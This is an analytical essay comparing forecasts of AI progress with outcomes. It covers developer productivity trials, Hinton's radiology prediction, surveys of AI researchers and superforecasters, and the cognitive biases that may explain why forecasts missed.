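METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero.

METR (2026) considers even these estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people. It thinks the true speed-up is likely larger than it estimated. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a speed-up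 of about 20% after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers, using assumptions chosen to favour a large effect.

Surveying people is easier but less trustworthy. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

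Company records provide better evidence. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured in pull requests (sets of code changes that a developer submits for review). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target ahead of the deadline.

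AI accounted for only part of that growth. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with coworkers' output in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, which is equivalent to spending about 32% less time on each pull request. That reduction falls between the developers' and the experts' forecasts for METR's trial. On this rough comparison, the forecasters were about a year too early.

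The comparison makes them look too good, though. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, and He and colleagues regard its gains as closer to an upper limit than to an industry average. The study did not randomly assign developers to use AI, and two stricter statistical methods gave smaller average effects that chance could explain. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. METR's trial took place entirely in mature projects, so the two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest.

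Reviewing all this code became harder. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68% as automated review took over. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is somewhat reassuring about quality, but this measure misses many kinds of defect.

### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the extra code becomes finished software. They matched developers who adopted AI with similar developers from a year earlier, using data on more than 100,000 people. These are the combined effects of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

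| Stage | Output with AI, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Their explanation is that people still have to review, combine and launch what the AI writes, so human effort becomes the bottleneck. They express this through the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, and estimate it at 0.25. In a simplified version with one stage, where code x and human effort h count equally, output is

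y = ((x⁻³ + h⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. If x and h are both 1, then y is 1. Multiplying the code by 2.8 raises output to 1.24, and even an infinite amount of code would raise it only to 1.26. Output can exceed 1.26 only if people do more of the remaining work or AI takes over some of it.

Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but no increase in total use of new apps during their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The data do not cover software that companies write for internal use, where the gains could be larger.

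### Hinton's forecast

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, told a machine learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). Joshua Gans, an economist who was there, recalls that the other AI researchers on stage did not object. A year later, the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel also said that radiologists would soon be out of work (Medical Brief, *AI changing radiology, but not replacing human input*).

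Many radiologists were more skeptical. Hinton said the idea was poorly received when he raised it at a hospital, and AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* describes it as highly controversial in the profession. These accounts don't show what radiologists expected to happen instead, and radiologists had an obvious interest in their jobs surviving.

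Gans and his co-authors gave a more specific answer in their book *Prediction Machines*. They listed five roles that would remain for humans in the short and medium term:

- choosing which image to take
- using images during medical procedures
- interpreting the machine's output
- training machines on new technologies
- overruling the machine, perhaps because of information it lacks

They did not promise that radiologists would keep these roles, since other specialists might take them over.

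Hinton's claim about accuracy has held up better than his advice about training. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that in 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. That result covered one disease in one type of image, but a broader one came in September 2026, close to the end of Hinton's ten years. 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026) reports that DAMO RADAR, a model from Alibaba and a hospital in Hangzhou, can recognise 146 conditions in abdominal CT scans. In a reading test, its average accuracy was higher than that of 23 of 26 radiologists.

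RADAR's average AUC was 0.913. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with a condition than to one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. At eight other hospitals, the average was slightly lower, at about 0.895. This is encouraging because, as Mousa notes, earlier tools' performance could fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a new hospital.

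The profession has grown in the meantime:

- **Jobs:** The number of active US radiologists rose by about 10% in a decade, according to an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. Job listings in March 2026 took an average of 130 days to fill.
- **Pay:** One survey put average pay at $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Mousa gives a lower figure of $520,000, but even that is 48% more than in 2015.
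- **Training:** US programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025.
- **Tools:** By 2025 US regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology. About half of US radiologists now use AI in some way, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*.

Some popular evidence for the boom concerns the wrong occupation. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, contrasts Hinton's prediction with a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. But technologists operate the scanners, and Hinton's forecast was about the doctors who interpret the images.

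### Why hospitals still need radiologists

Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work. Mousa cites a 2012 study at three hospitals in which it took up 36% of their time. They spent the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI did all the reading and nothing else changed, the remaining work would take 64% as long, and each radiologist could handle at most

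1 / 0.64 ≈ 1.56

times as many cases. Current tools save much less. RADAR cut reading time by 30.7% in its test, which would free about 11% of the working day for a radiologist who divided their time like those in the study.

A reader of Mousa's essay objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read images. If reading takes 80% of someone's time, fully automating it would let them handle five times as many cases. Hinton's forecast may therefore be more accurate for these radiologists than for those who work closely with patients and other doctors.

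Most tools are also narrow. A typical model answers one question about one kind of image, such as whether a chest CT shows lung nodules, so a radiologist would need dozens of them for a normal day's work. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of scans. RADAR is much broader, though it is still a specialised model and covers only the abdomen.

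Good test results have misled hospitals before. In 1998, US regulators approved software for spotting breast cancer after trials suggested that it improved accuracy, and by 2010 doctors were using it to help read about 74% of mammograms. But researchers found that clinics that had adopted it did 20% more biopsies without detecting more cancers. Some doctors seem to have assumed that an image was clear if the software didn't flag anything.

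Rules and insurance also keep doctors involved. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Regulators demand much stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover such software, since one faulty program could harm a great many patients.

Finally, reading scans faster can increase demand for them. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, one Vancouver hospital's radiologists became 98% more productive at CT scans within a year. No radiologists lost their jobs. Doctors ordered more scans, and US imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. An ageing population has added to demand since then.

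### Tasks and occupations

Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about timing but not direction. His 2016 statement combined a forecast about AI reading images, which was within his expertise, with advice about a whole occupation he knew only as an outsider. John Mongan, a radiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, says in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* that forecasters like Hinton "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology". The labour economist David Autor sees the same mistake more widely, and says such predictions "underestimate the complexity of the work that people actually do" (quoted in New Savanna, 2025).

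An outsider can therefore be right about a task but wrong about the occupation, while a specialist knows what else the work involves. Programming fits this pattern in 2026, as AI writes far more code and people struggle to review it. But the distinction between task and occupation doesn't fully explain the METR trial. Those developers chose the tasks and knew what each one involved, yet they still expected AI to make them faster. Knowing the work seems to have reduced their optimism, but not enough.

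### Delay or error

An optimist could reply that these forecasts will still come true, only later than predicted. There is good evidence for this in programming, where the tools that slowed developers down in early 2025 had much more capable successors within a year. In radiology, Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, argues that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie replies that AI is not ready to do so on any meaningful scale.

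A forecaster who says "wrong on timing" should give a new date, because otherwise no outcome could count against the prediction. Timing also mattered for the decision Hinton was discussing. A US radiology residency often takes five or six years, so if programmes had stopped admitting trainees in 2016, they would have stopped producing new radiologists in the early 2020s, when hospitals needed more.

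The hours of radiologists' time each scan requires are a better test of whether AI will eventually replace radiologists than the number of radiologists, because growing demand can keep that number up even as AI saves labour. The test is most useful where the law and insurers allow AI to read scans alone. If the main obstacles are legal, the hours per scan should fall sharply once the rules change. If the hours stay about the same even with accurate tools and permissive rules, Hinton was wrong about the occupation and not just early.

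In programming, releases of finished software may or may not catch up with the growth in code. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete alone raised commits by about 40% and releases by 10%, while all three generations of tools together raised them by 180% and 30%. Releases are growing, as the delay explanation predicts, but the gap between commits and releases has widened. If it narrows as companies reorganise their work and AI takes over more of the reviewing, the optimists were wrong only about the timing. If it keeps widening as models improve, they overestimated how much of a programmer's job is writing code.

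## How specialists compare with other forecasters

Specialists misjudged AI in most of the cases so far, but outsiders often did no better. The table compares the cases.

| Who forecast | When | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlQuraishi, protein researcher | Dec 2018 | Average structure score of about 85 by 2022 | About 85 on hard targets in 2020 | Date 2 years too late | Published judgement with a date |
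| ECMWF scientists | 2020–21 | Neural networks "unlikely" to replace physical weather models | Networks more accurate by late 2022 | Too low, size unclear | Published judgement |
| Neuroscientists | Undated | Decoding language from fMRI is laughable | Gist decoded by 2023 | Too low, size unknown | Recollection |
| Hypermind users, mostly generalists | 2021 | 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | 50.3% | 38 points too low | Dated forecast |
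| Tournament experts | 2022 | 8.6% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 | Brier score 0.84 | Dated forecast |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% chance of the same | Gold in July 2025 | Brier score 0.95 | Dated forecast |
| AI experts on LEAP | 2025 | 10% chance of a Millennium problem by 2027 | Solved in Sept 2026 | Brier score 0.81 | Dated forecast |
| AI experts on LEAP | 2025 | 75% on FrontierMath by end of 2030 | 94% by Sept 2026 | Date over 4 years too late | Dated forecast |
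| Litt, mathematician | Mar 2025 | Under 25% chance of AI writing top-journal papers alone by 2030 | Conceded in Aug 2026, terms not yet met | Unsettled | Dated bet |
| Biology and biosecurity experts | Before Apr 2025 | AI matches a top virology team after 2030 | Matched by Apr 2025 | Date over 5 years too late | Dated forecast |
| AI Digest respondents | Around the start of 2025 | 40% on FrontierMath by end of 2025 | 40.7% | Under 1 point | Dated forecast |
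| The same respondents | Around the start of 2025 | AI company revenue of $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low by nearly half | Dated forecast |
| Virologists | Before the trial's results | 40% of beginners with AI succeed in the laboratory | 5.2% | 35 points too high | Dated forecast |
| Superforecasters | Before the trial's results | 16% succeed | 5.2% | 11 points too high | Dated forecast |
| Machine learning experts | 2025 | Programmers need 38% less time with AI | 19% more | 57 points too high | Dated forecast |
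| Hinton, AI researcher | 2016 | AI outperforms radiologists within 5–10 years, so stop training them | About 10% more US radiologists | Too high about the occupation | Published judgement with a date |

Whether the forecasts were too high or too low depended more on the question than on who answered it. Nearly all the capability forecasts were too low, but forecasts of AI's effect on beginners doing laboratory work, experienced programmers and the job of radiologist were too high.

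Forecasts of revenue and adoption do not fit that split. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026. They reached $100 billion by July of that year. Most forecasters also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. They were right that large effects on GDP and employment would not have appeared yet.

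### Experts, superforecasters and the public

Domain experts came closer than superforecasters on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament, but virologists did worse than superforecasters on the laboratory trial. Neither result is much of a guide to which group to trust in general. Across all 38 tournament questions that have resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute found that only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group of participants from the least accurate, a gap that chance could explain. A sample of the educated public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is about the distance between the 50th percentile and the 3rd.

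Speciality also seems to matter little among AI experts. LEAP, the monthly expert panel, compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers with one another on each question. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

The public expected less progress than LEAP's experts on 71% of comparable forecasts and more on 21%. Most of those questions run to 2030 or later, so it is too early to tell which group is more accurate. But in Todd's scoring of recent forecasts, the public was among the furthest behind.

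Generalists also differ in how well they forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in Steinhardt's benchmark contests, the Metaculus crowd was about as well calibrated as Steinhardt himself, while Hypermind's forecasters missed by the widest margin. In 2021, nobody could have judged whether to rely on a forecast just from knowing that generalists made it.

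The 2022 tournament showed that trend extrapolation is hard for any of these groups to beat, but forecasters still have to choose which trend to extrapolate. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster rate would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old and new rates. The new rate continued, so his forecasts were too low, even though he expected more progress than most people did.

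### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

Most of these questions date from 2021 or later, when language models were already improving quickly. Older questions provide a useful check. In 2016, Katja Grace surveyed 352 machine learning researchers about 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a high-school history essay.

The writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), compared the researchers' median predicted dates with what had happened. Six milestones had come earlier than they expected and six later, and he judged their forecasts "just right". Only one prediction they had been 90% sure of failed, which was that AI would have beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then.

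The Brier score is less flattering. Judged by what AI had publicly achieved by February 2023, the researchers scored about 0.21, when answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. They had expected roughly nine milestones by then, and ten had happened. Moving all their dates in either direction would have made the score worse:

| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every wait 1.5 times as long | 0.26 |
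| Every wait 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| **As the researchers gave them** | **0.21** |
| Every wait 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled at random among the milestones | 0.31 |

This is good evidence against a general bias towards slowness in 2016. It is weaker evidence of skill. Ten milestones out of 32 is 31%, and someone who had simply said 31% every time would have scored

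0.31 × 0.69 ≈ 0.21

which is as good as the researchers did. Nobody could have known that percentage in advance, so getting the overall pace right was an achievement. The poor score for shuffled dates also suggests that the researchers had some idea which milestones would come first. But they did not know enough about the order to beat a flat guess at the right rate.

The 0.21 depends on who judges the milestones. It was 0.19 before the scorer changed two verdicts, one on StarCraft and one on explaining moves in a computer game. A researcher at AI Impacts objected to counting the milestone for sorting lists in Python as met, because it allowed the AI only a definition and some examples, and language models had seen plenty of published sorting code.

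The history essay shows how much the scoring method matters. The researchers had given it a 10% chance within two years and a 50% chance within seven. Alexander counted it as achieved in 2023, the median year, which made the forecast perfect. The Brier calculation left it out, partly because a teacher had given two ChatGPT essays below-average marks. Including it would have counted as a bad miss and raised the score to 0.24, because the cut-off fell at five and a half years and the calculation used the 10% figure for any date between two and seven years.

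Judges also cannot tell from a missed milestone alone that a forecast was wrong, because Grace had asked when a well-funded laboratory *could* reach each milestone within a year if it chose to. The only reason AI has not mastered Angry Birds may be that no serious laboratory tried.

The "just right" verdict also covers only the years to early 2023. The researchers' median forecast was that AI would prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals in 2066. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came 40 years earlier, although the full milestone also required AI to come up with the theorems.

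### The surveys since 2016

Grace put the same questions to a new group of about 740 researchers in summer 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. By the time Alexander checked, nine milestones had happened, all earlier than the median forecast. The researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Some of the nine had happened before the survey. For example, an AI called Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected that to happen in 2027.

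Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, regardless of when they are asked. In the six years between the two surveys, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later. If researchers always predicted that AI would write a history essay in about seven years, their 2016 forecast would look accurate and their 2022 forecast badly wrong. The accuracy of the first survey may therefore have been partly luck.

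The surveys are better known for their forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, meaning machines that, without help, can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2059 in *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022). A year later, the date fell to 2047 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who surveyed 2,778 researchers.

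None of these dates deserves much weight, because small changes in wording move them by decades. Grace also asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which is nearly the same question. The 2016 answer to that was 2138, a difference of 77 years, and the gap was still 69 years in 2023. Asking for a probability instead of a year matters as well. In 2016 the median researcher gave AI even odds of composing a top-40 song within ten years. When the question was how likely this was within ten years, the median answer was 27.5%. The published dates also depend on how analysts turn each person's answers into a curve and then combine the curves, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

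AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of the newest round, which took place in 2024. In one result that Todd highlights, the median researcher in December 2024 expected AI to solve a mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium problems around 2054. AI did so 21 months later. LEAP's experts were much closer when they made their forecasts the following summer, although their question was easier to satisfy.

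LEAP asked its own version of the human-level question in April and May 2026. To qualify, an AI had to outperform strong professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that would happen, the experts' median forecast was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, so the two groups again hardly differed.

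### Forecasts by people who build AI

Executives at AI companies have access to unreleased models and a commercial reason to sound confident, and their forecasts have a mixed record. Hassabis's January 2025 forecast about a Millennium problem was off by only a couple of months, but others were less accurate. In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) recounts that the first deadline passed in September 2025 without this happening. In December 2024, Elon Musk said it was "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, but it did not. Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss,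 but that judgment depends on what counts as joining.

The Ledger had settled five forecasts by September 2026. It counted one as correct, a prediction of olympiad gold by 2025, and four as wrong, including Hinton's forecast about radiologists. Five forecasts is a very small sample, and the site is meant to log the loudest predictions, which are probably bolder than what the same people say in private.

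Todd judges the executives less harshly, suggesting that anyone who heard "six months" and assumed six to eighteen months would have done quite well. Amodei's forecast fits this rule at his own company. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its Claude model had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, 18 months after his forecast. But he was predicting code in general, and Anthropic's engineers adopted these tools earlier than most.

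The AI 2027 scenario, whose lead author Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, overestimated the pace of change on most measures but underestimated revenue growth. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

The team behind the scenario has since moved its forecasts earlier. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave even odds that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this puts AI's contribution to progress five months ahead of the scenario, and all of them now expect such a system in 2027. METR's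 estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the old speed, so the five-month figure could easily be wrong.

### Remembered surprises

The table at the start of this section is a biased sample. People write about AlphaFold 2 because it was surprising, but they seldom write about a field that advances at the pace its specialists expected, or more slowly. For example, the 2016 researchers gave even odds of a laundry-folding robot by about 2021, and few essays discuss why that forecast was too optimistic.

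Selection like this can make accurate forecasters look biased. Suppose specialists in 50 fields each give a 10% chance to some breakthrough within five years, and that 10% is right. About five of the breakthroughs will happen. Someone who looks only at those five will see that experts gave each one a 10% chance. If the events were independent, the chance of all five happening would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, which looks like proof of bias even though the forecasts were correct.

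Sets of questions chosen before anyone knew the answers guard against selective memory. The 2016 survey shows no overall bias up to early 2023. The 2022 survey and the AI questions in the 2022 tournament show underestimates every time, while AI Digest's benchmark forecasts for 2025 were too high in some cases and too low in others. Selective memory therefore doesn't fully explain the underestimates of AI capability since 2021, though they are less uniform than the famous cases suggest. Even these sets are not perfectly neutral, because the people who write forecasting questions probably favour benchmarks that companies are working hard to beat.

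Hindsight adds a second distortion, which affects anyone who judges an old forecast. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave students a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. He told each of four groups that a different outcome had occurred, and told a fifth group nothing about how the war ended. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been.

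Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory about a 34% chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it about 57%. Students who believed one of the other outcomes had happened also rated that outcome as more likely, and they gave more weight to the details that pointed towards it. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, but this barely reduced the effect.

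Readers who know about AlphaFold 2 are in the same position as those students. To them, the 2018 jump in scores looks like an obvious sign of what was coming, and AlQuraishi's reasons for caution look like excuses. A fair test would show the 2018 evidence to structural biologists who don't know what happened next, but there are probably few of them.

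## Why specialists' forecasts lagged

Specialists' forecasts of what models could do were mostly too low, and selective memory explains only part of this. Psychologists have studied several habits of thought that might explain more, but seldom in people forecasting technology. A good explanation must also account for the forecasts that were too high.

### Anchoring on the field's own methods

Anchoring means starting from an available number or idea and adjusting it too little. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune spin, then said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number it landed on. They then estimated the percentage itself. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop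 at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

A specialist might anchor on last year's benchmark score or on the field's existing methods. The closest experiments on anchoring on methods concern the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution stops people from finding a better one. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet showed strong chess players a position and asked for the shortest forced win. All the players quickly saw a well-known five-move checkmate, but the position also had a less familiar one in three moves. The researchers then moved one piece so that the familiar checkmate no longer worked. They gave weaker players only this second version.

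| Players | Skill above average (standard deviations) | Found the short win with the familiar one available | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | Not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | Not tested | 0% |

Masters distracted by the familiar solution performed about as well as Class B players who weren't distracted, a drop of roughly three standard deviations in skill. The researchers also tracked the eye movements of another group of Candidate Masters. These players said they were looking for a shorter win, but their eyes kept returning to the squares in the win they had already found.

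Greater expertise weakens the Einstellung effect. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet found in *Inflexibility of Experts* that the strongest chess players were the least prone to it. The effect also depends on the familiar method being good enough. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) tested positions in which the familiar move was a blunder. All the experts avoided it, though Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One* reports that there were only 17 of them.

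This explanation fits weather forecasting, where the physical models were excellent and still improving, and protein structure prediction, where AlQuraishi called the habit of predicting contacts and then folding "entrenched". It fits Dueben less well, since he had published a neural weather model himself before he called the approach unlikely to succeed. It doesn't fit the programmers in METR's trial, who expected AI to save them time even though they had worked on their projects for years.

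The Einstellung effect is well established in chess and simple puzzles. Its role in forecasting is only a reasonable guess, because finding a better move is a different task from predicting when someone else will find one.

Anchoring may also distort how people combine probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people chose between bets on drawing marbles:

- Draw a red marble once from a bag that is half red. The chance is 50%.
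- Draw red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, replacing the marble each time. The chance is 0.9⁷, or 48%.
- Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red. The chance is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%.

Most people preferred betting on seven reds in a row to betting on the single draw, and preferred the single draw to at least one red in seven tries, so they chose the worse bet both times. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people start from the chance of red on any one of the seven draws, 90% in the first bet and 10% in the last, and don't adjust it enough.

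A breakthrough needs only one team to succeed. If seven teams each have an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 52%. A forecaster who anchors on the 10% could judge every team correctly and still put the total much too low. Beginners who must complete three laboratory tasks need every step to go well, so a forecaster who anchors on the chance of completing one step would tend to expect too much of them. Anchoring could therefore make forecasts of capability too low and forecasts of impact too high. This is a conjecture, and it does not explain why forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue.

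### The bitter lesson

The AI researcher Rich Sutton offers an explanation in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computing power have ultimately beaten methods with human knowledge built in. Most researchers work as if computing power were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But computing gets cheaper so quickly that far more of it becomes available in slightly longer than a typical research project takes.

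In *A Better Lesson*, a reply to Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objects that the general methods also need human ingenuity, only in different places. *The Wrong Classroom* (2019) summarises his point as saying that people's choices of design and architecture made the famous successes work. AlphaFold 2 supports this point, because although it learned from data, its designers built the network around aligned protein sequences and three-dimensional geometry.

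*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) uses Stockfish, the strongest chess program, as a counterexample because it does not rely on computing power alone. The exception is only partial, because Stockfish searches enormous numbers of positions, and search is one of the general methods Sutton recommends. The essay's other objection is more useful to forecasters. More computing can improve a program only if somebody can define and measure a good result, and many organisations can't do that for their own work.

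Sutton's lesson would have corrected the specialists' caution about weather forecasts and olympiad answers, which are easy to score. But it might have encouraged Hinton's mistake about radiologists, whose whole job is much harder to score. Sutton also knew how his examples had turned out when he chose them. His lesson is a good reason to doubt that a field's expertise must be built into a model, but it can't be used to predict when a general method will win.

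### Treating growth as linear

People are poor at estimating compound growth. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from one to eight. The median estimate was 512 when the numbers were written in ascending order and 2,250 in descending order. The right answer is 40,320. The students had time for only the first few multiplications and did not raise their estimates enough from there.

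In their classic experiments, reported in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 and asked what it would reach several steps later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so five more steps take the series to about 22,000. In some versions, two thirds of the answers were less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help. Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast (2020) found that Americans similarly underestimated how fast coronavirus cases were growing.

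The 2022 tournament's very low forecasts of training costs may be an example, since those costs had been multiplying for years.

But linear thinking is a poor explanation for many other low forecasts, which were lower than a straight line would have given. According to Murphy and colleagues, the best FrontierMath score rose from 1% in June 2024 to 29% in August 2025, or about two percentage points a month. At that pace it would reach 75% after another

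(75 − 29) / 2 = 23 months

in July 2027. The median expert on LEAP expected 75% by the end of 2030. The actual score reached 94% by September 2026, so a straight line would also have been too low, but much less so. LEAP's time-horizon forecasts likewise implied that growth would slow sharply after 2026. These experts seem to have expected progress to run out, which is a different mistake from failing to imagine compound growth.

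Many of AI Digest's respondents multiplied the starting revenue figure instead of adding to it, so they did not treat growth as linear either. So although underestimating exponential growth is one of the best-tested errors in the laboratory, it explains few of the AI forecasts.

### Judging difficulty by human standards

Forecasters can't directly sense what is hard for machines, so they may rely on what is hard for people. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that this can be backwards. Computers could already play checkers or do intelligence tests at an adult level, but it was very difficult to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. He argued that seeing and moving had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things without noticing how complex they are. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and people find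 it hard because they are not very good at it.

Moravec's paradox is the observation that skills people find easy, such as perception and movement, are often harder for machines than skills people find difficult, such as formal reasoning. It fits the results of a 2016 survey of AI researchers, who expected robotics to advance sooner than it did, and language and programming later than they did.

How hard problems are for humans can also mislead forecasters within a single subject. One forecaster, writing for Epoch AI, had expected FrontierMath scores to clearly exceed 50% by the end of 2025. He thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast, because 75% of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. The actual score was 40.7%. He concluded that these levels do not neatly separate the problems models can solve from those they can't, partly because models can sometimes guess an answer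 from an informal argument.

Forecasts for OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, were too low for a related reason. Some respondents assumed that a machine would do these tasks as people do, by looking at a screen, and they expected slow progress because language models were weak at interpreting images. But many of the tasks don't require the graphical interface.

Fithian's analysis of software tasks shows that a task's difficulty differs for humans and machines, but it doesn't show how often forecasters confuse the two. Such confusion is also a poor explanation for protein structure and weather, since nobody can work out a protein's structure or next week's weather in their head. Specialists in those fields were comparing neural networks with other programs.

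### Inputs from outside the field

A field's history may be a poor guide to its future when money, engineers and computing power arrive from elsewhere. Protein structure prediction, for example, had progressed slowly without a team like DeepMind's, and AlQuraishi treated the company's arrival as a one-time gain.

One LEAP panellist made this mistake explicitly about the Millennium problems, doubting that there were "many economic incentives" to build AI that could solve them, since most commercially useful tasks are far easier. OpenAI then used millions of dollars' worth of computing on its attempt. Some panellists with high forecasts had considered such inputs, and expected AI companies to keep investing in mathematics because it brings prestige and helps other research. One thought that existing models could already score well over 30% on FrontierMath with enough computing power, although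 the record was then 19%.

The specialists' error can't have been only a failure to foresee large corporate teams. The clearest counterexample is Ryan Keisler's weather model, which he built alone. The specialists also knew the data, since ECMWF had produced ERA5 and biologists had built the database of protein structures.

The evidence for this explanation comes from case histories, not experiments. The explanation is most convincing for fields such as protein structure, where a company arrived with resources that academics had never had, and less convincing for recent forecasts by AI specialists, who know how much AI companies spend.

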